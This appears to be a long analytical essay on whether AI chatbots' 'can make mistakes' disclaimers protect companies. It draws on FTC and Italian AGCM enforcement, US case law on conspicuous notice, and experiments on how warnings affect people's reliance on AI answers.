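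In August 2025 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco let California buyers sue together over Tesla's claim that its cars had all the hardware they needed for full self-driving. On an earnings call in April 2026 Musk said, according to Migliaccio & Rathod, that the third generation of that hardware "simply does not have the capability" to drive unsupervised. But on 16 October 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out Lin's order because the buyers could not show that all of them had been exposed to Tesla's claim. The court did not decide whether the claim was false. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the drivers have asked the full court to reconsider.

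The Kentucky owner's complaint, filed before this ruling, illustrates the difficulty. David Waller says he relied on Tesla's order page and on more than a dozen news articles about Musk's predictions, and few other buyers will have read the same ones. Chatbot users face the same obstacle, perhaps in a worse form, because each has seen a different mixture of advertisements, interviews and posts, while the company can show that they all had the same warning on the screen. In a class action, the advertising is therefore harder to prove than the warning. A regulator doesn't have this problem, because it only has to show what the marketing was likely to convey.

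### The robot lawyer and the AI detector

In September 2024, the FTC announced a case against DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The company told customers that they could sue for assault without a lawyer and produce valid legal documents in no time. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's, and had not hired or retained lawyers to check it. DoNotPay settled without admitting liability. The order, which became final in early 2025, required the company to pay $193,000 and write to people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also bars DoNotPay from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence to support the claim.

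Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the company claimed to have developed the tool on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but had tuned the underlying model only on academic writing. Independent testing put its accuracy on general text at 53%, slightly better than chance. The FTC's order, final in August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about the effectiveness of such products without competent and reliable evidence. Workado must also keep that evidence, email its customers about the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance.

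Both cases rest on substantiation, a part of deception law. When a company makes a factual claim about how well its product works, the FTC assumes customers believe the company has a reasonable basis for it. A company that has run no tests therefore misleads customers even if the claim happens to be true.

Neither case depended on an error warning, but one would fairly clearly have done little. If Workado had printed "may make mistakes" beside its 98% accuracy claim, a customer would have taken the mistakes to be the other 2%, when the real error rate on general text was 47%. No reader would infer from "can make mistakes" that nobody had checked how many. DoNotPay could have written "we have not tested this against a lawyer's work", but that would have contradicted its advertisement.

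State officials have brought similar cases. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' charts for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the attorney general thought was probably inaccurate. The company denied any wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it defines and calculates such numbers if it uses them in marketing. The advertised rate was in effect an error warning with a number, which made it more informative than the usual warning but also gave the state a specific claim to test.

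### How far the FTC will go now

The FTC's policy has since become friendlier to AI companies, though less so for this sort of claim than for others. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to review its earlier orders and reverse any that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December 2025 the FTC reversed its order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. That case was about what users might do with the product, and the FTC's two Republican commissioners had dissented from it. They had voted for the case against DoNotPay, which was about what the company said about itself.

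The FTC's order against Workado became final a month after the Action Plan, under the same Republican leadership that later set aside the Rytr order. So a company that advertises a number it has not tested still runs a real risk. The FTC looks much less likely to bring a case on a subtler theory, such as the claim that an interface's confident tone overstates its reliability. Contested cases may also be slower for the agency. DoNotPay and Workado both settled, but since the Fifth Circuit's decision in *Intuit*, a company in that circuit that wants to contest a case can insist on having it heard in federal court.

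### Copilot

Microsoft's terms for Copilot, as quoted by TechSpot, warn that it "can make mistakes, and it may not work as intended". They also say the product is for entertainment only. Meanwhile, Microsoft has built Copilot into Windows 11 and its office software and sold a line of computers called Copilot+ PCs.

The warning about mistakes is defensible beside that marketing because useful office software sometimes fails, and a buyer can believe both messages. The name "Copilot" also helps a little because it implies that someone else is in charge, whereas "Autopilot" suggests that nobody needs to be.

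The entertainment clause contradicts the marketing, since people buy a spreadsheet assistant for work. Microsoft's best answer is that its business product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, has separate terms, so the clause never covered paid office work. But the contradiction remains for the consumer version, which is also sold as a help with everyday tasks, and few customers will know which Copilot they are using. Microsoft called the clause "legacy language", effectively conceding that it no longer described the product. That would make the clause awkward to cite against a user who relied on Copilot for something serious.

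In June 2025 the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulatory body, reviewed Microsoft's claim that up to 75% of Copilot users say they are more productive. The underlying study had measured how productive people felt, so the figure was accurate as a report of opinions, but readers would take it as a measurement of output. The division recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or change it to make the basis clear, though compliance is voluntary.

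### Experts on demand

AI companies make their boldest claims when they launch new models. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said using it was like talking to a "PhD-level expert in anything". A month earlier Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok chatbot, had said that on academic questions Grok 4 was "better than PhD level in every subject, no exceptions". According to TechSpot, xAI warns in its terms that the output may contain hallucinations and may "not accurately reflect real people, places or facts".

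Most of these pairs are not flat contradictions. Musk's "no exceptions" referred to subjects rather than individual answers, and he limited the claim to academic questions. At the same launch, he said the model might at times lack common sense, which is a franker qualifier than anything in a footer. As with Tern's claim to match an accountant, the warning is compatible with the advertised claim but cannot excuse it if it is false. "PhD-level" therefore has to be justified by test results, and the companies have a decent case. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, people with doctorates in the relevant field scored about 65%, and OpenAI reported 88% for the strongest version of GPT-5.

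The word "anything" is the weakest part of Altman's version. GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, so a score on it is little evidence of whether the model can tell a tenant when an appeal is due or has correctly read a scanned letter. A customer who hears "expert in anything" will include those tasks, and the line under the text box does not exclude them. OpenAI could call the phrase puffery, but companies do not usually support puffery with benchmark scores. Under the FTC's approach, the claim is defensible for the subjects tested but open to challenge for the rest.

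Advertising for health features is more careful. OpenAI introduced GPT-5 as its best model for health questions and stated in the same announcement that ChatGPT does not replace a medical professional. ChatGPT Health, announced in January 2026, lets users connect medical records and fitness apps. OpenAI says it is meant to support medical care, not for diagnosis or treatment. These qualifiers clarify the claims because they appear beside them and describe a use that suits the product, such as preparing for an appointment.

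Problems are more likely to start when people use the product. Somebody who uploads a blood test and asks whether to worry is asking for something close to a diagnosis. If the assistant answers like a doctor, the answer contradicts the announcement, and the user will probably remember the answer. The law is also stricter about health. The FTC presumes that health claims are material, and since January 2026 a California statute has barred AI products from suggesting, in their advertising or in operation, that a licensed health professional is providing the advice when none is.

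### "True on average"

The companies' best defence of most of these pairs is that a capability claim describes typical performance and a warning describes the exceptions. A car maker may advertise a reliable car and still print a phone number for breakdowns. If GPT-5 beats most specialists on most questions, then "expert-level" and "can make mistakes" are both true, and a reasonable adult understands them together.

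This argument is stronger than critics usually acknowledge. The FTC used to tolerate diet advertisements that showed somebody who had lost an extraordinary amount of weight above the words "results not typical". It stopped doing so in 2009, partly because its own research had found that viewers still expected similar results. Those advertisements were much worse than the AI companies' because they promoted the exception. AI companies promote the ordinary result and disclose the exception in small print, so a buyer who believes the headline will usually be right.

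The reply works only if the advertised average accuracy is close to the average for the questions a customer asks. Suppose an assistant gets 99% of 900 routine questions right and 60% of 100 difficult ones. It answers 951 out of 1,000 correctly, so its maker can truthfully advertise 95%. A customer with a difficult question will expect a wrong answer one time in twenty, but the real rate is two in five. "Can make mistakes" is accurate for both kinds of question, so it doesn't help customers tell them apart. Workado's 98% accuracy claim failed in roughly this way, because the tool had been tuned on one kind of text and sold for all kinds.

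Customers can't detect such a gap themselves, because each sees only a few answers and often cannot tell which are wrong. The company can find it by breaking down its test results by subject. Once it has found a weak area, "true on average" is a poor excuse for leaving that area out of both the advertisement and the warning.

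## Conspicuousness: whether the warning can be noticed and understood

The second premise of the notice argument is that the user could have noticed and understood the warning. A company can advertise its assistant honestly and still fail to warn people if it puts the warning where they don't look or uses words they can't follow. American law has several tests for whether a warning is "conspicuous," and their criteria differ, so a company can pass one and fail another.

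### The FTC's test

The FTC sets the strictest standard. Its *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) define a clear and conspicuous disclosure as one that is difficult to miss and that ordinary consumers can easily understand. Text should stand out through its size, contrast, location and time on screen. In interactive media, including the internet, it should also be "unavoidable". According to Public Citizen's *The FTC’s Unavoidable Clear and Conspicuous Standard*, the FTC explained that a disclosure is avoidable if people can miss it by not clicking a link.

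The Guides have limited authority. The FTC wrote them with paid endorsers in mind to explain how it interprets the law against deception, and advertisers follow them voluntarily. But the agency has used similar language elsewhere, sometimes with numerical requirements. According to the Arizona Association of Realtors' *Mortgage Assistance Relief Services (“MARS”) Rule Definition of “Clear and Prominent”*, companies that sell mortgage relief online must make their disclosures visible without scrolling, in type as large as the largest in the advertisement.

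The FTC has also wavered on whether a disclosure behind a link can be conspicuous. When it adopted a rule on subscriptions in 2024, it dropped a sentence from the draft that would have ruled this out, accepting that phone screens made such a ban nearly impossible to follow. Venable's *Are Hyperlinked Disclosures Clear and Conspicuous* (2024) describes this as a 180-degree shift, though the FTC still wanted the disclosure to be unavoidable. A federal appeals court threw out the whole rule in July 2025 on procedural grounds.

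### The test for warranty disclaimers

The Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, gives buyers an implied warranty that goods are fit for their ordinary purposes. A seller can exclude this warranty of merchantability in writing, but the exclusion must mention merchantability and be conspicuous. JD Supra's *On Being Conspicuous* gives the traditional definition, under which a term is conspicuous if a reasonable person "ought to have noticed it". The code's definition used to include examples, such as headings in capitals and contrasting type, but amendments drafted in 2022 moved them out of the definition and require judges to consider the totality of the circumstances.

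Capital letters alone don't make a disclaimer conspicuous. In the 1967 Massachusetts case described in Casebriefs' *Hunt v. Perkins Machinery Co., Inc*, the seller of a boat engine had printed its disclaimer in bold capitals on the back of the order form. The front mentioned "terms and conditions" but didn't direct the buyer to the other side, and the form was still attached to its pad when the buyer signed. The court held that the disclaimer was not conspicuous.

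The Uniform Commercial Code's test for conspicuousness depends more on whether buyers would notice a disclaimer than on whether they would understand it. A seller who prints "merchantability" in large type has done most of what the code requires, even though few buyers could define the word. The FTC would ask whether ordinary people understood it. The code covers goods, and a chatbot that runs on a company's own servers is probably a service. Providers still write their warranty disclaimers in capitals in case a court applies the code or borrows from it.

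### Agreeing to terms online

Courts use a different test when a company argues that a user accepted its terms on a website. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Circuit Courts Provide Contrasting Perspectives*, the site must give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, and the user must do something, such as click a button, that unambiguously shows agreement.

In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to enforce licence terms against people who had downloaded free software. The page mentioned the terms only below the download button, where users had no reason to scroll. The same court ruled for Uber in *Meyer v. Uber* (2017), where the notice and a link to the terms were directly under the registration button, in dark type on an uncluttered white screen that needed no scrolling. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial* (2022), the Ninth Circuit rejected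 a notice in tiny grey type, much smaller than the text around it, with links in the same grey.

The Ninth Circuit's *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025) went further. A customer had bought a subscription to gym classes through a landing page and three more screens. She sued after ClassPass resumed charges it had paused during the pandemic, and the company argued that she had agreed to arbitrate. The court found no conspicuous notice on the landing page or the first screen, and no clear agreement on the other two, partly because the notices' wording did not match the buttons she clicked. Fenwick's *That’s a Wrap* adds that the court criticised small grey type outside the user's natural path through sign-up. The dissenting judge thought that modern internet users would not "just breeze past this notice", according to Crowell & Moring's *ClassPass’ Petition for Rehearing Will Tell the Future of Sign-In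 Wrap Agreements*.

Six weeks later the court reached the same result in *Godun v. JustAnswer*. According to Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Reinforces Stricter Standards for Online User Agreements*, one of the judges wrote separately to call for "a more sensical approach". But a 2026 ruling, *Blackburn v. ClassPass*, favored the company. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass’ TOS Formation?* (2026) describes a customer who joined through Facebook in 2019 and reactivated her membership in 2023. Small differences in layout can decide these cases, and a company can't be sure in advance that a court will accept its screens.

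In all of them, the user only had to notice that terms existed. Uber won without showing that its customer knew about the arbitration clause. An AI provider could therefore enforce a clause that puts the risk of wrong answers on a user who never learned that answers might be wrong. Winning on the contract wouldn't establish that the user knew of the danger. A provider that argues "you were warned" needs something closer to the FTC's test, because its argument depends on what the user could have understood.

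### The grey line under the chat box

Size and contrast are usually the disclaimer's weakest features, since it tends to be smaller and paler than the answers above it. The standard way to measure contrast on the web is to add 0.05 to each colour's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and divide the lighter colour's total by the darker colour's. Black on white gives 1.05/0.05, or 21. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, asks for at least 4.5 for ordinary text in its accessibility guidelines. On a white page, a mid-grey with a brightness of 0.32 gives 1.05/0.37, or about 2.8. A darker grey with a brightness of 0.10 gives 7, and a provider can make that change in an afternoon. Courts don't apply this formula, but the judges in *Berman* and *Chabolla* objected to small grey type.

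The FTC (2013) told online advertisers to put a disclosure as close as possible to the claim it qualifies, and to build the limitation into the claim itself where practical. The warning under a chatbot's input box is close to where people type, but a false claim may be two screens further up in a long answer. If the user copies that part of the answer into an email, the email won't include the warning.

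The warning line is well timed because it is on screen both when the user asks and when they read the answer. That is far better than a clause they may have scrolled past at sign-up a year before.

Users don't have to click or scroll to reach the disclaimer, so it is unavoidable in the sense that the FTC uses for links. It may still be easy to miss. The FTC's 2013 guidance tells advertisers to consider whether other parts of the page draw attention away from a disclosure, and a chatbot's answer can do that because it is what users came to read. Without evidence of what users recall seeing, a court could decide either way, and the company is best placed to collect that evidence.

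"Can make mistakes" is plain wording and much better than "hallucination", but it can still mislead users about the kind of mistake to expect. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 54% of people thought that generative AI makes typos and grammatical errors at least sometimes. Current models rarely make those errors and are more likely to invent something, such as a court case. A user who proofreads an answer and finds no slips may believe they have heeded the warning.

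The appeals judges looked at each of ClassPass's three screens separately. In its request for a rehearing, ClassPass argued that the screens together gave better notice than any one of them. A chatbot provider could make this argument more strongly, because someone who asks ten questions a day will have had the same warning in view for 3,650 questions in a year. That person can hardly say they never had a chance to see it, though a first-time user can. Kelley and colleagues advise companies against repeating vague warnings at every prompt, but they accept that new users may need such reminders more often. Whether people act differently after noticing a warning is a separate question, which experiments can test.

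**Voice.** A smart speaker, phone call or car assistant has no text box to put a disclaimer under. Under the FTC's Guides, a claim that people hear needs a disclosure they can hear, at a volume and speed they can follow, so a notice in the app's settings would not be enough. Some state laws suggest putting the disclosure at the start. DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) reports that New Jersey requires businesses that use bots to sell goods or real estate to disclose the bot at the start of the interaction. That law covers disclosure of the bot, not of its possible errors. An opening sentence about errors would be easy to add, but it would be a weak warning for someone who asks about a drug dose twenty minutes later, and repeating it before every answer would be very irritating. A better warning is probably a hedge inside the answer,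 at the point where the system's confidence is lowest.

### Health warnings behind "Show more"

A disclaimer under the text box is at least on the same screen as the answer. In February 2026 the Guardian reported, in a story the Irish Examiner republished as *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, that people who searched Google for medical advice saw no disclaimer with the first AI summary. They saw one only if they clicked "Show more" and read to the end of the additional text, where it appeared in a smaller, lighter font. It advised them to consult a professional and warned that "AI responses may include mistakes".

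This clearly fails the FTC's test, because readers who do nothing won't see the warning. It resembles *Specht*, where the terms were below a button that people had no reason to scroll past. Lack of space is a weak excuse, since the sentence about mistakes is five words long. Sonali Sharma, who researches medical AI at Stanford, told the Guardian that a summary at the top of the page reassures people, which discourages them from reading further. If Sharma is right, the people most at risk are the least likely to reach the warning.

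Google did not dispute where the disclaimers were, but said that AI Overviews "frequently mention seeking medical attention" within the summary where appropriate. This is a reasonable point, since advice inside the summary is closer to the claim than any footer and fits the question. But advice to see a doctor doesn't tell the reader that the summary may be wrong, and an error can make that advice fail. If a summary gives too high a limit for a blood test and tells readers to see a doctor if their result is above it, a patient whose result is between the true limit and the false one will follow the advice and not see a doctor.

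Google had also said publicly that AI Overviews would tell people when they should consult an expert or check what they had read. A regulator could test this factual claim about Google's warnings like any other. Google has since removed the summaries from some medical searches, but not all.

### Specific enough to use

A red banner reading "Answers may be wrong" would be easy to notice and understand, but it would not help anyone decide which answer to check. A warning's prominence is separate from its specificity, and the rule on merchantability treats them separately by requiring an exclusion to be conspicuous and to contain a particular word. Some of the people Kelley and colleagues surveyed asked for more specific information about how often AI is wrong, which categories are more reliable, and how to check quickly.

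In securities law, the "bespeaks caution" doctrine lets a court dismiss a fraud suit over a failed forecast if the company surrounded the forecast with enough warnings that no reasonable investor would have been misled. The best-known case concerns the Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. Donald Trump's companies sold $675 million in bonds to pay for it, and stated in the prospectus that they believed the casino's income would cover the debt. When it didn't, bondholders sued. In 1993 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against them because the prospectus had explained that the casino had never operated, was larger than any other in the city, and might not earn enough to pay its debts. Judge Edward Becker wrote that such warnings have to be "substantive and tailored" to the particular forecast, so a blanket statement that the investment is risky is ordinarily not enough.

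In 1995 Congress gave similar protection to forecasts accompanied by "meaningful cautionary statements". In *Slayton v. American Express* (2010), the Second Circuit criticized warnings that had stayed the same while the company learned more about its portfolio's problems, although the company won on another ground.

By this standard, "can make mistakes" is boilerplate. The wording is the same for a recipe and a tax return, and it doesn't change when the provider's own tests find that the system is weak in a subject. But the comparison with securities law holds only in part. The doctrine protects forecasts and opinions, while most chatbot answers are statements of present fact, so even a well-tailored warning would not bring those answers under its protection. Tailoring is also easier for a company selling one bond than for a provider whose system writes a new answer every time. And securities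 law assumes that investors read long documents, which someone asking a chatbot about a rash is unlikely to do.

In 1996 Milton Pollack, a federal judge in New York, compared a company that warns of a risk it knows has already come true to a hiker who warns a companion about a ditch when he knows the Grand Canyon is one foot away. An AI provider is in a similar position if its tests have found a subject the model handles badly and it still warns only that the model "can make mistakes."

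### Italy and the hallucination warnings

Italy's competition and consumer protection authority, the Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato (AGCM), has examined AI error warnings more closely than most regulators. In April 2025 it opened a case against DeepSeek, the Chinese chatbot company. The only notice in the chat window was "AI-generated, for reference only". In its opening letter, the AGCM called this "excessively generic" and objected that it appeared in English even when users wrote and received answers in Italian. The home, sign-up and login pages had no warning. DeepSeek's terms of use said that outputs might contain errors, but they were also in English, and users could reach them only through a link at the bottom of the home page.

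The chatbot was free, but the AGCM treated the choice to use it instead of a competitor's as a commercial decision that consumer law protects. It added that the missing information could also affect later decisions people made while wrongly believing the answers were fully reliable. This partly answers the doubt about whether EU law covers a decision to trust a single answer.

DeepSeek replied that no company has found a way to eliminate hallucinations and that its users already had enough information, but it offered changes, which the AGCM (2025) made binding on 16 December. DeepSeek agreed to show a permanent Italian banner under the text box that reads, in English, "AI-generated content. Always check the accuracy of the answers, which may contain inaccuracies". It also agreed to put the same warning above the button on its sign-up page, translate its terms and link to them from the banner,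 and place an extra notice within answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance. DeepSeek's *Formulario impegni* (2025), which sets out these commitments, also covers technical work to reduce hallucinations, such as filtering poor training data and penalising made-up answers in training.

The AGCM thought the new banner would work because of its colour, font and type size, its Italian wording, its link to the terms, the word "always" and the explicit mention of inaccuracies. These are sensible improvements, but the new text is still generic and close to the line that ChatGPT already showed. The notice inside answers is closer to a specific warning because the subject of the question triggers it, but its wording is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

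The AGCM closed the case without deciding whether DeepSeek's old notice was illegal, or who pays when a user relies on a false answer. If DeepSeek breaks its promises, it faces a fine of €10,000 to €10 million.

Two similar cases followed, one of them involving the French company Mistral. Mistral argued that everybody knows AI systems hallucinate, that its help centre had a page on the subject, and that its answers generally suggested checking where necessary. The AGCM (2026) did not rule on these arguments, because in February it accepted commitments from Mistral too. Mistral promised to display a permanent line, with sufficient contrast against the background, that reads in effect "Le Chat can make mistakes. Check the answers." For its phone app, where space is short, the accepted version is only "Possible errors in the answers", with a link to learn more. The AGCM praised both versions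 as a clear invitation to verify, although the shorter one doesn't ask users to check the answers.

The other case was against the company behind NOVA AI, an app that gives access to several companies' chatbots. According to the AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026), the company agreed to make clear that the app only passes on the chatbots' answers, without combining or processing them. Users who compare answers in the app will at least know that NOVA AI has not checked them.

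## What experiments show about warnings and reliance

The third premise of the notice argument is that the user could have acted on the warning with reasonable effort, so relying on the answer was the user's choice. Experiments have tested parts of this premise. Two randomised studies found that ChatGPT's own warning line had no significant effect on what people did with the AI's output. A third found that a differently worded disclaimer helped with one kind of task but not another.

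### From noticing a warning to acting on it

A warning changes behaviour only if people notice it, understand it, believe it matters for the answer in front of them, and act on it. If four people in five passed each step, only 41% would pass all four. Size, contrast and plain wording help people notice and understand a warning. Experimenters usually put the warning where participants can hardly miss it, so their results mainly show whether people believe the warning matters and act on it.

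The research review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and acting on it. All 18 studies it tabulates looked at whether people relied on the AI, but only six looked at checking and two at doubt. When a warning doesn't change people's final decisions, it is therefore often unclear whether they ignored it, doubted the answer without checking, or checked and missed the error. The review is still fairly clear that general warnings, though among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt, had the weakest and most mixed effects.

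One likely reason is that a generic warning tells most people something they already believe. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, who work for Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, most people already thought generative AI makes mistakes, whether or not they used it.

People who know this don't always check the AI's answers. Only 13% of those who answered the question about checking said they always did, and about a quarter described comparing the AI's answer with another source. Some had checked at first and stopped once they trusted the tool. Others used AI only for things that didn't matter much, which is a good reason not to check.

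People's recorded behaviour can look less careful than these self-reports suggest. The review describes an experiment by Liu and colleagues, who planted plausible falsehoods in a model's answers and logged how 77 people used those answers. The people who relied on the model most tended to copy whole paragraphs and skip reading the task properly. They also hesitated over false statements but accepted them despite their doubts.

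### ChatGPT's own warning in two trials

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 fourth-year medical students three short, ambiguous case histories, each with signs of two illnesses. After picking a diagnosis, students read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, that supported the other one, and they could then switch. A randomly chosen group also saw a prominently displayed warning, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students switched 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

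The title claims a little more than the trial showed. The students gave the AI's advice about half the weight that people typically give an adviser in such experiments, so a warning had little reliance to reduce. The estimate is also imprecise, since the data are compatible with the warning either halving or doubling the odds of switching diagnosis. Because the cases were deliberately ambiguous, the trial couldn't show whether the warning served its purpose of helping students tell good advice from bad. The warning may have led students to put in more effort. Among those who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the warned group explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of the others, but this difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

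The second trial, reported in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025), used a larger and more ordinary group of 603 American adults. Each read an article, which for most was a one-sided case for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich end up benefiting everyone. The researchers had generated this case with ChatGPT 3.5, already an old model. One group saw ChatGPT's warning line after the article. Another first read a 174-word passage explaining why AI text can be biased or invented. Everyone then rated how far they agreed with statements about the theory.

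The warning line did not significantly change people's trust in AI or how much the article influenced them. The longer passage lowered trust in AI but still didn't significantly reduce the article's influence, so people can distrust AI in general and still be persuaded by a particular piece of AI text. The researchers suggest that readers didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with the arguments.

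In a second experiment, with 620 people, the researchers added a 77-word correction after the article. It stated that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and summarised the main criticisms of the theory. The correction reduced the article's influence, but not significantly more than the general passage did. With either text, readers' views were statistically indistinguishable from those of people who had never read the misleading arguments.

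A correction like this is about as specific as a warning can get. A chatbot provider can rarely offer one, because it would have to know that the answer was wrong, in which case it could give a better answer instead. The experiment also tested how a deliberately slanted article persuades readers, so it is weaker evidence about people who ask a chatbot factual questions.

### A disclaimer that helped

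The best evidence for the companies comes from *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). The researchers gave 400 Americans two hard logical reasoning questions each from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and asked them to estimate how many objects were in the jars shown in two photographs. Participants answered alone, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again. Half of the advice on the LSAT questions was deliberately wrong. One group's advice ended with a reminder to verify the information and adapt it to the problem, because the model might not have the full context.

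On the LSAT questions, people who had seen no disclaimer and disagreed with the model switched to its answer 66% of the time when it was right and 56% of the time when it was wrong. With the disclaimer, the figures were 71% and 44%. People got better at choosing when to listen to the model, rather than just becoming more suspicious of everything, which is the usual worry about warnings.

The researchers also tried two more elaborate designs. One highlighted the words where the model's uncertainty was highest, and the other showed the model's reasoning for an answer without stating the answer. Both made people more resistant to bad advice, but people also seemed to take less of the good advice. Neither design significantly improved their judgement overall, and both did worse than the plain sentence at the end.

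This finding has several limits. The disclaimer didn't significantly improve people's judgement on the jars. The LSAT result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), in a study that made many comparisons. People with the disclaimer still accepted 44% of the bad advice, and their final scores weren't significantly better than anyone else's. The experiment also made people think before they saw the AI's answer, which most chatbot users don't do. The disclaimer was part of the advice and gave a reason for checking, so it was a better warning than a grey line under a text box.

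The participants were also new to the disclaimer. They saw it four times in about ten minutes, whereas a daily user of a chatbot has the same line on screen for years. People tend to stop responding to a signal that repeats without consequence, which psychologists call habituation. Bo and colleagues expect this to happen with AI disclaimers and suspect that the disclaimers work best for new or occasional users, but they didn't test this.

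Direct evidence about habituation to AI warnings is thin. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, a student's exploratory survey of 52 people, claims to have found signs of "banner blindness", meaning that people had learned to overlook warnings at the top of a page. The claim rests on people rating a warning's influence on them at 3.11 out of 5 when it was in a banner and 3.12 when there was no warning. That people reported moderate influence from a warning they hadn't seen mostly shows that they are poor judges of what influenced them. More usefully, one respondent said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations and so increased their confidence in it. If many people react like that, some warnings will backfire, but one remark can't show how many do.

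People are still likely to get used to warnings, but the trials above don't show how quickly a warning loses its effect, because participants had only a few minutes with it. Short experiments probably overstate how well warnings work.

### Saying where the system fails

A specific warning could avoid some of these problems. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with 225 people who spotted fake hotel reviews, labelled satellite photographs or identified birds. The researchers prepared the AI's answers in advance so that they could control its mistakes. They told participants that it was 90% accurate. It was 95% accurate on most items, but in each task it was only 40% accurate on one kind of item and 20% accurate on another. For those items, one group also saw a note saying, for example, that the model was 20% accurate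 for this type.

People with the AI and the notes did better than people with no AI on the reviews and the birds, but not on the satellite photographs, where unaided people already scored about 90%. Adding the notes to the AI did not significantly improve overall accuracy in any task. The research review says the notes improved error verification and appropriate reliance across all three domains, which is more favorable than the original results.

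On one pair of similar woodpeckers, the AI misled people so badly that they did worse than people without it, and the notes reversed this effect. On fake reviews, the notes gave no significant benefit on the items they flagged. People working alone judged only about 56% of the reviews correctly, so even when they knew the AI was probably wrong, they had little better basis for an answer. A warning that correctly flags an unreliable answer is useful only to people who can find a better one.

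The notes also seemed to make people more willing to accept the AI's answers without a note. This is usually good, since 95% of those answers were right, but it makes errors in them easier to miss.

A company that knows where its AI system fails can sometimes fix the problem. But Cabrera and colleagues point out that fixing one weakness in a model often creates others, and that the data needed may be expensive. In the meantime, the company can tell users where the system fails.

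### When a check is worth making

These results make more sense once the cost of checking is part of the picture. Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, d the chance that a check would find the error, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c the cost of checking, in money, time and effort. Someone who doesn't check expects to lose p × L. Someone who checks pays c, and loses L only if the answer is wrong and the check misses it, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is cheaper when:

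p × d × L > c

In a hypothetical case, an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, a wrong answer would cost $100, and a check would catch 80% of errors but take $5 worth of time. The check is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × $100, or $4, so a sensible person skips it. If a specific warning raises the person's estimate of the chance of error to 30%, the check is worth $24, and a sensible person makes it. If the estimate stays at 5% but a wrong answer would cost $10,000, the check is worth $400.

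If users already know that AI makes mistakes, the label "can make mistakes" doesn't change their estimate of whether a particular answer is wrong, because it appears beside every answer, right or wrong. Similarly, a smoke alarm that rang all day would ring during every fire but wouldn't help anyone detect one.

Suppose a provider builds a flag that appears on 57% of wrong answers and 7% of right ones. Out of 10,000 answers, 500 are wrong. The flag appears on 285 of those and on 665 of the right ones, so 30% of the 950 flagged answers are wrong. A user who checks only the flagged answers spends $4,750 and catches 228 errors, which saves $22,800. Without the flag, checking every answer would cost $50,000 and save $40,000, so the user would be better off checking none. But 215 errors carry no flag, and a user who checks only flagged answers will miss them all.

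A generic warning can change p for the few people who think that AI never errs, and it might teach a first-time user something. It can also work as a reminder, since people don't run this calculation before every question and may forget to be careful. That is probably the best explanation of why a plain disclaimer helped on the LSAT questions, where people couldn't look anything up and could verify an answer only by thinking again.

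The formula also suggests a way to help users without predicting which answers are wrong. If a link to the right paragraph of a reliable source cuts the cost of a check from $5 to $1, a check with a $4 benefit becomes worthwhile. This fits the studies covered in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, where source citations reduced reliance on wrong answers. Explanations alone, which make an answer feel complete but no easier to check, increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike.

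For low-stakes questions, this reasoning favours the companies. A user who skips a $5 check worth $4 has made a reasonable bet, and it isn't obviously unfair for that user to bear the occasional $100 loss. But it is odd for a company to blame the user for not checking, since checking everything would have cost more than it saved.

### High-stakes answers

When $10,000 is at stake, a check is worth making with or without a warning, so a company can argue that any sensible user would have made it. This argument is strong in some cases. The New York lawyer who filed ChatGPT's invented citations could have looked each of them up in minutes, and a search for a case that doesn't exist nearly always exposes it. But the argument depends on users having a realistic idea of how likely the answer is to be wrong and a check with a decent chance of catching the error, and with serious questions people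 often have neither. How much the public's general knowledge that AI makes mistakes counts against a user in court is a separate, legal question.

Somebody who believes that a chatbot is wrong once in 2,000 answers will value a check on a $10,000 decision at 0.0005 × 0.8 × $10,000, or $4, and skip it. A warning that the chatbot "can make mistakes" is compatible with that belief. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with a chatbot, people who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot's answer was right and worse when it was wrong. This is a correlation, but it is what one would expect if trust determines the user's estimate of the error rate. As models improve, people will have good reason to trust them more, and will scrutinize the remaining errors less.

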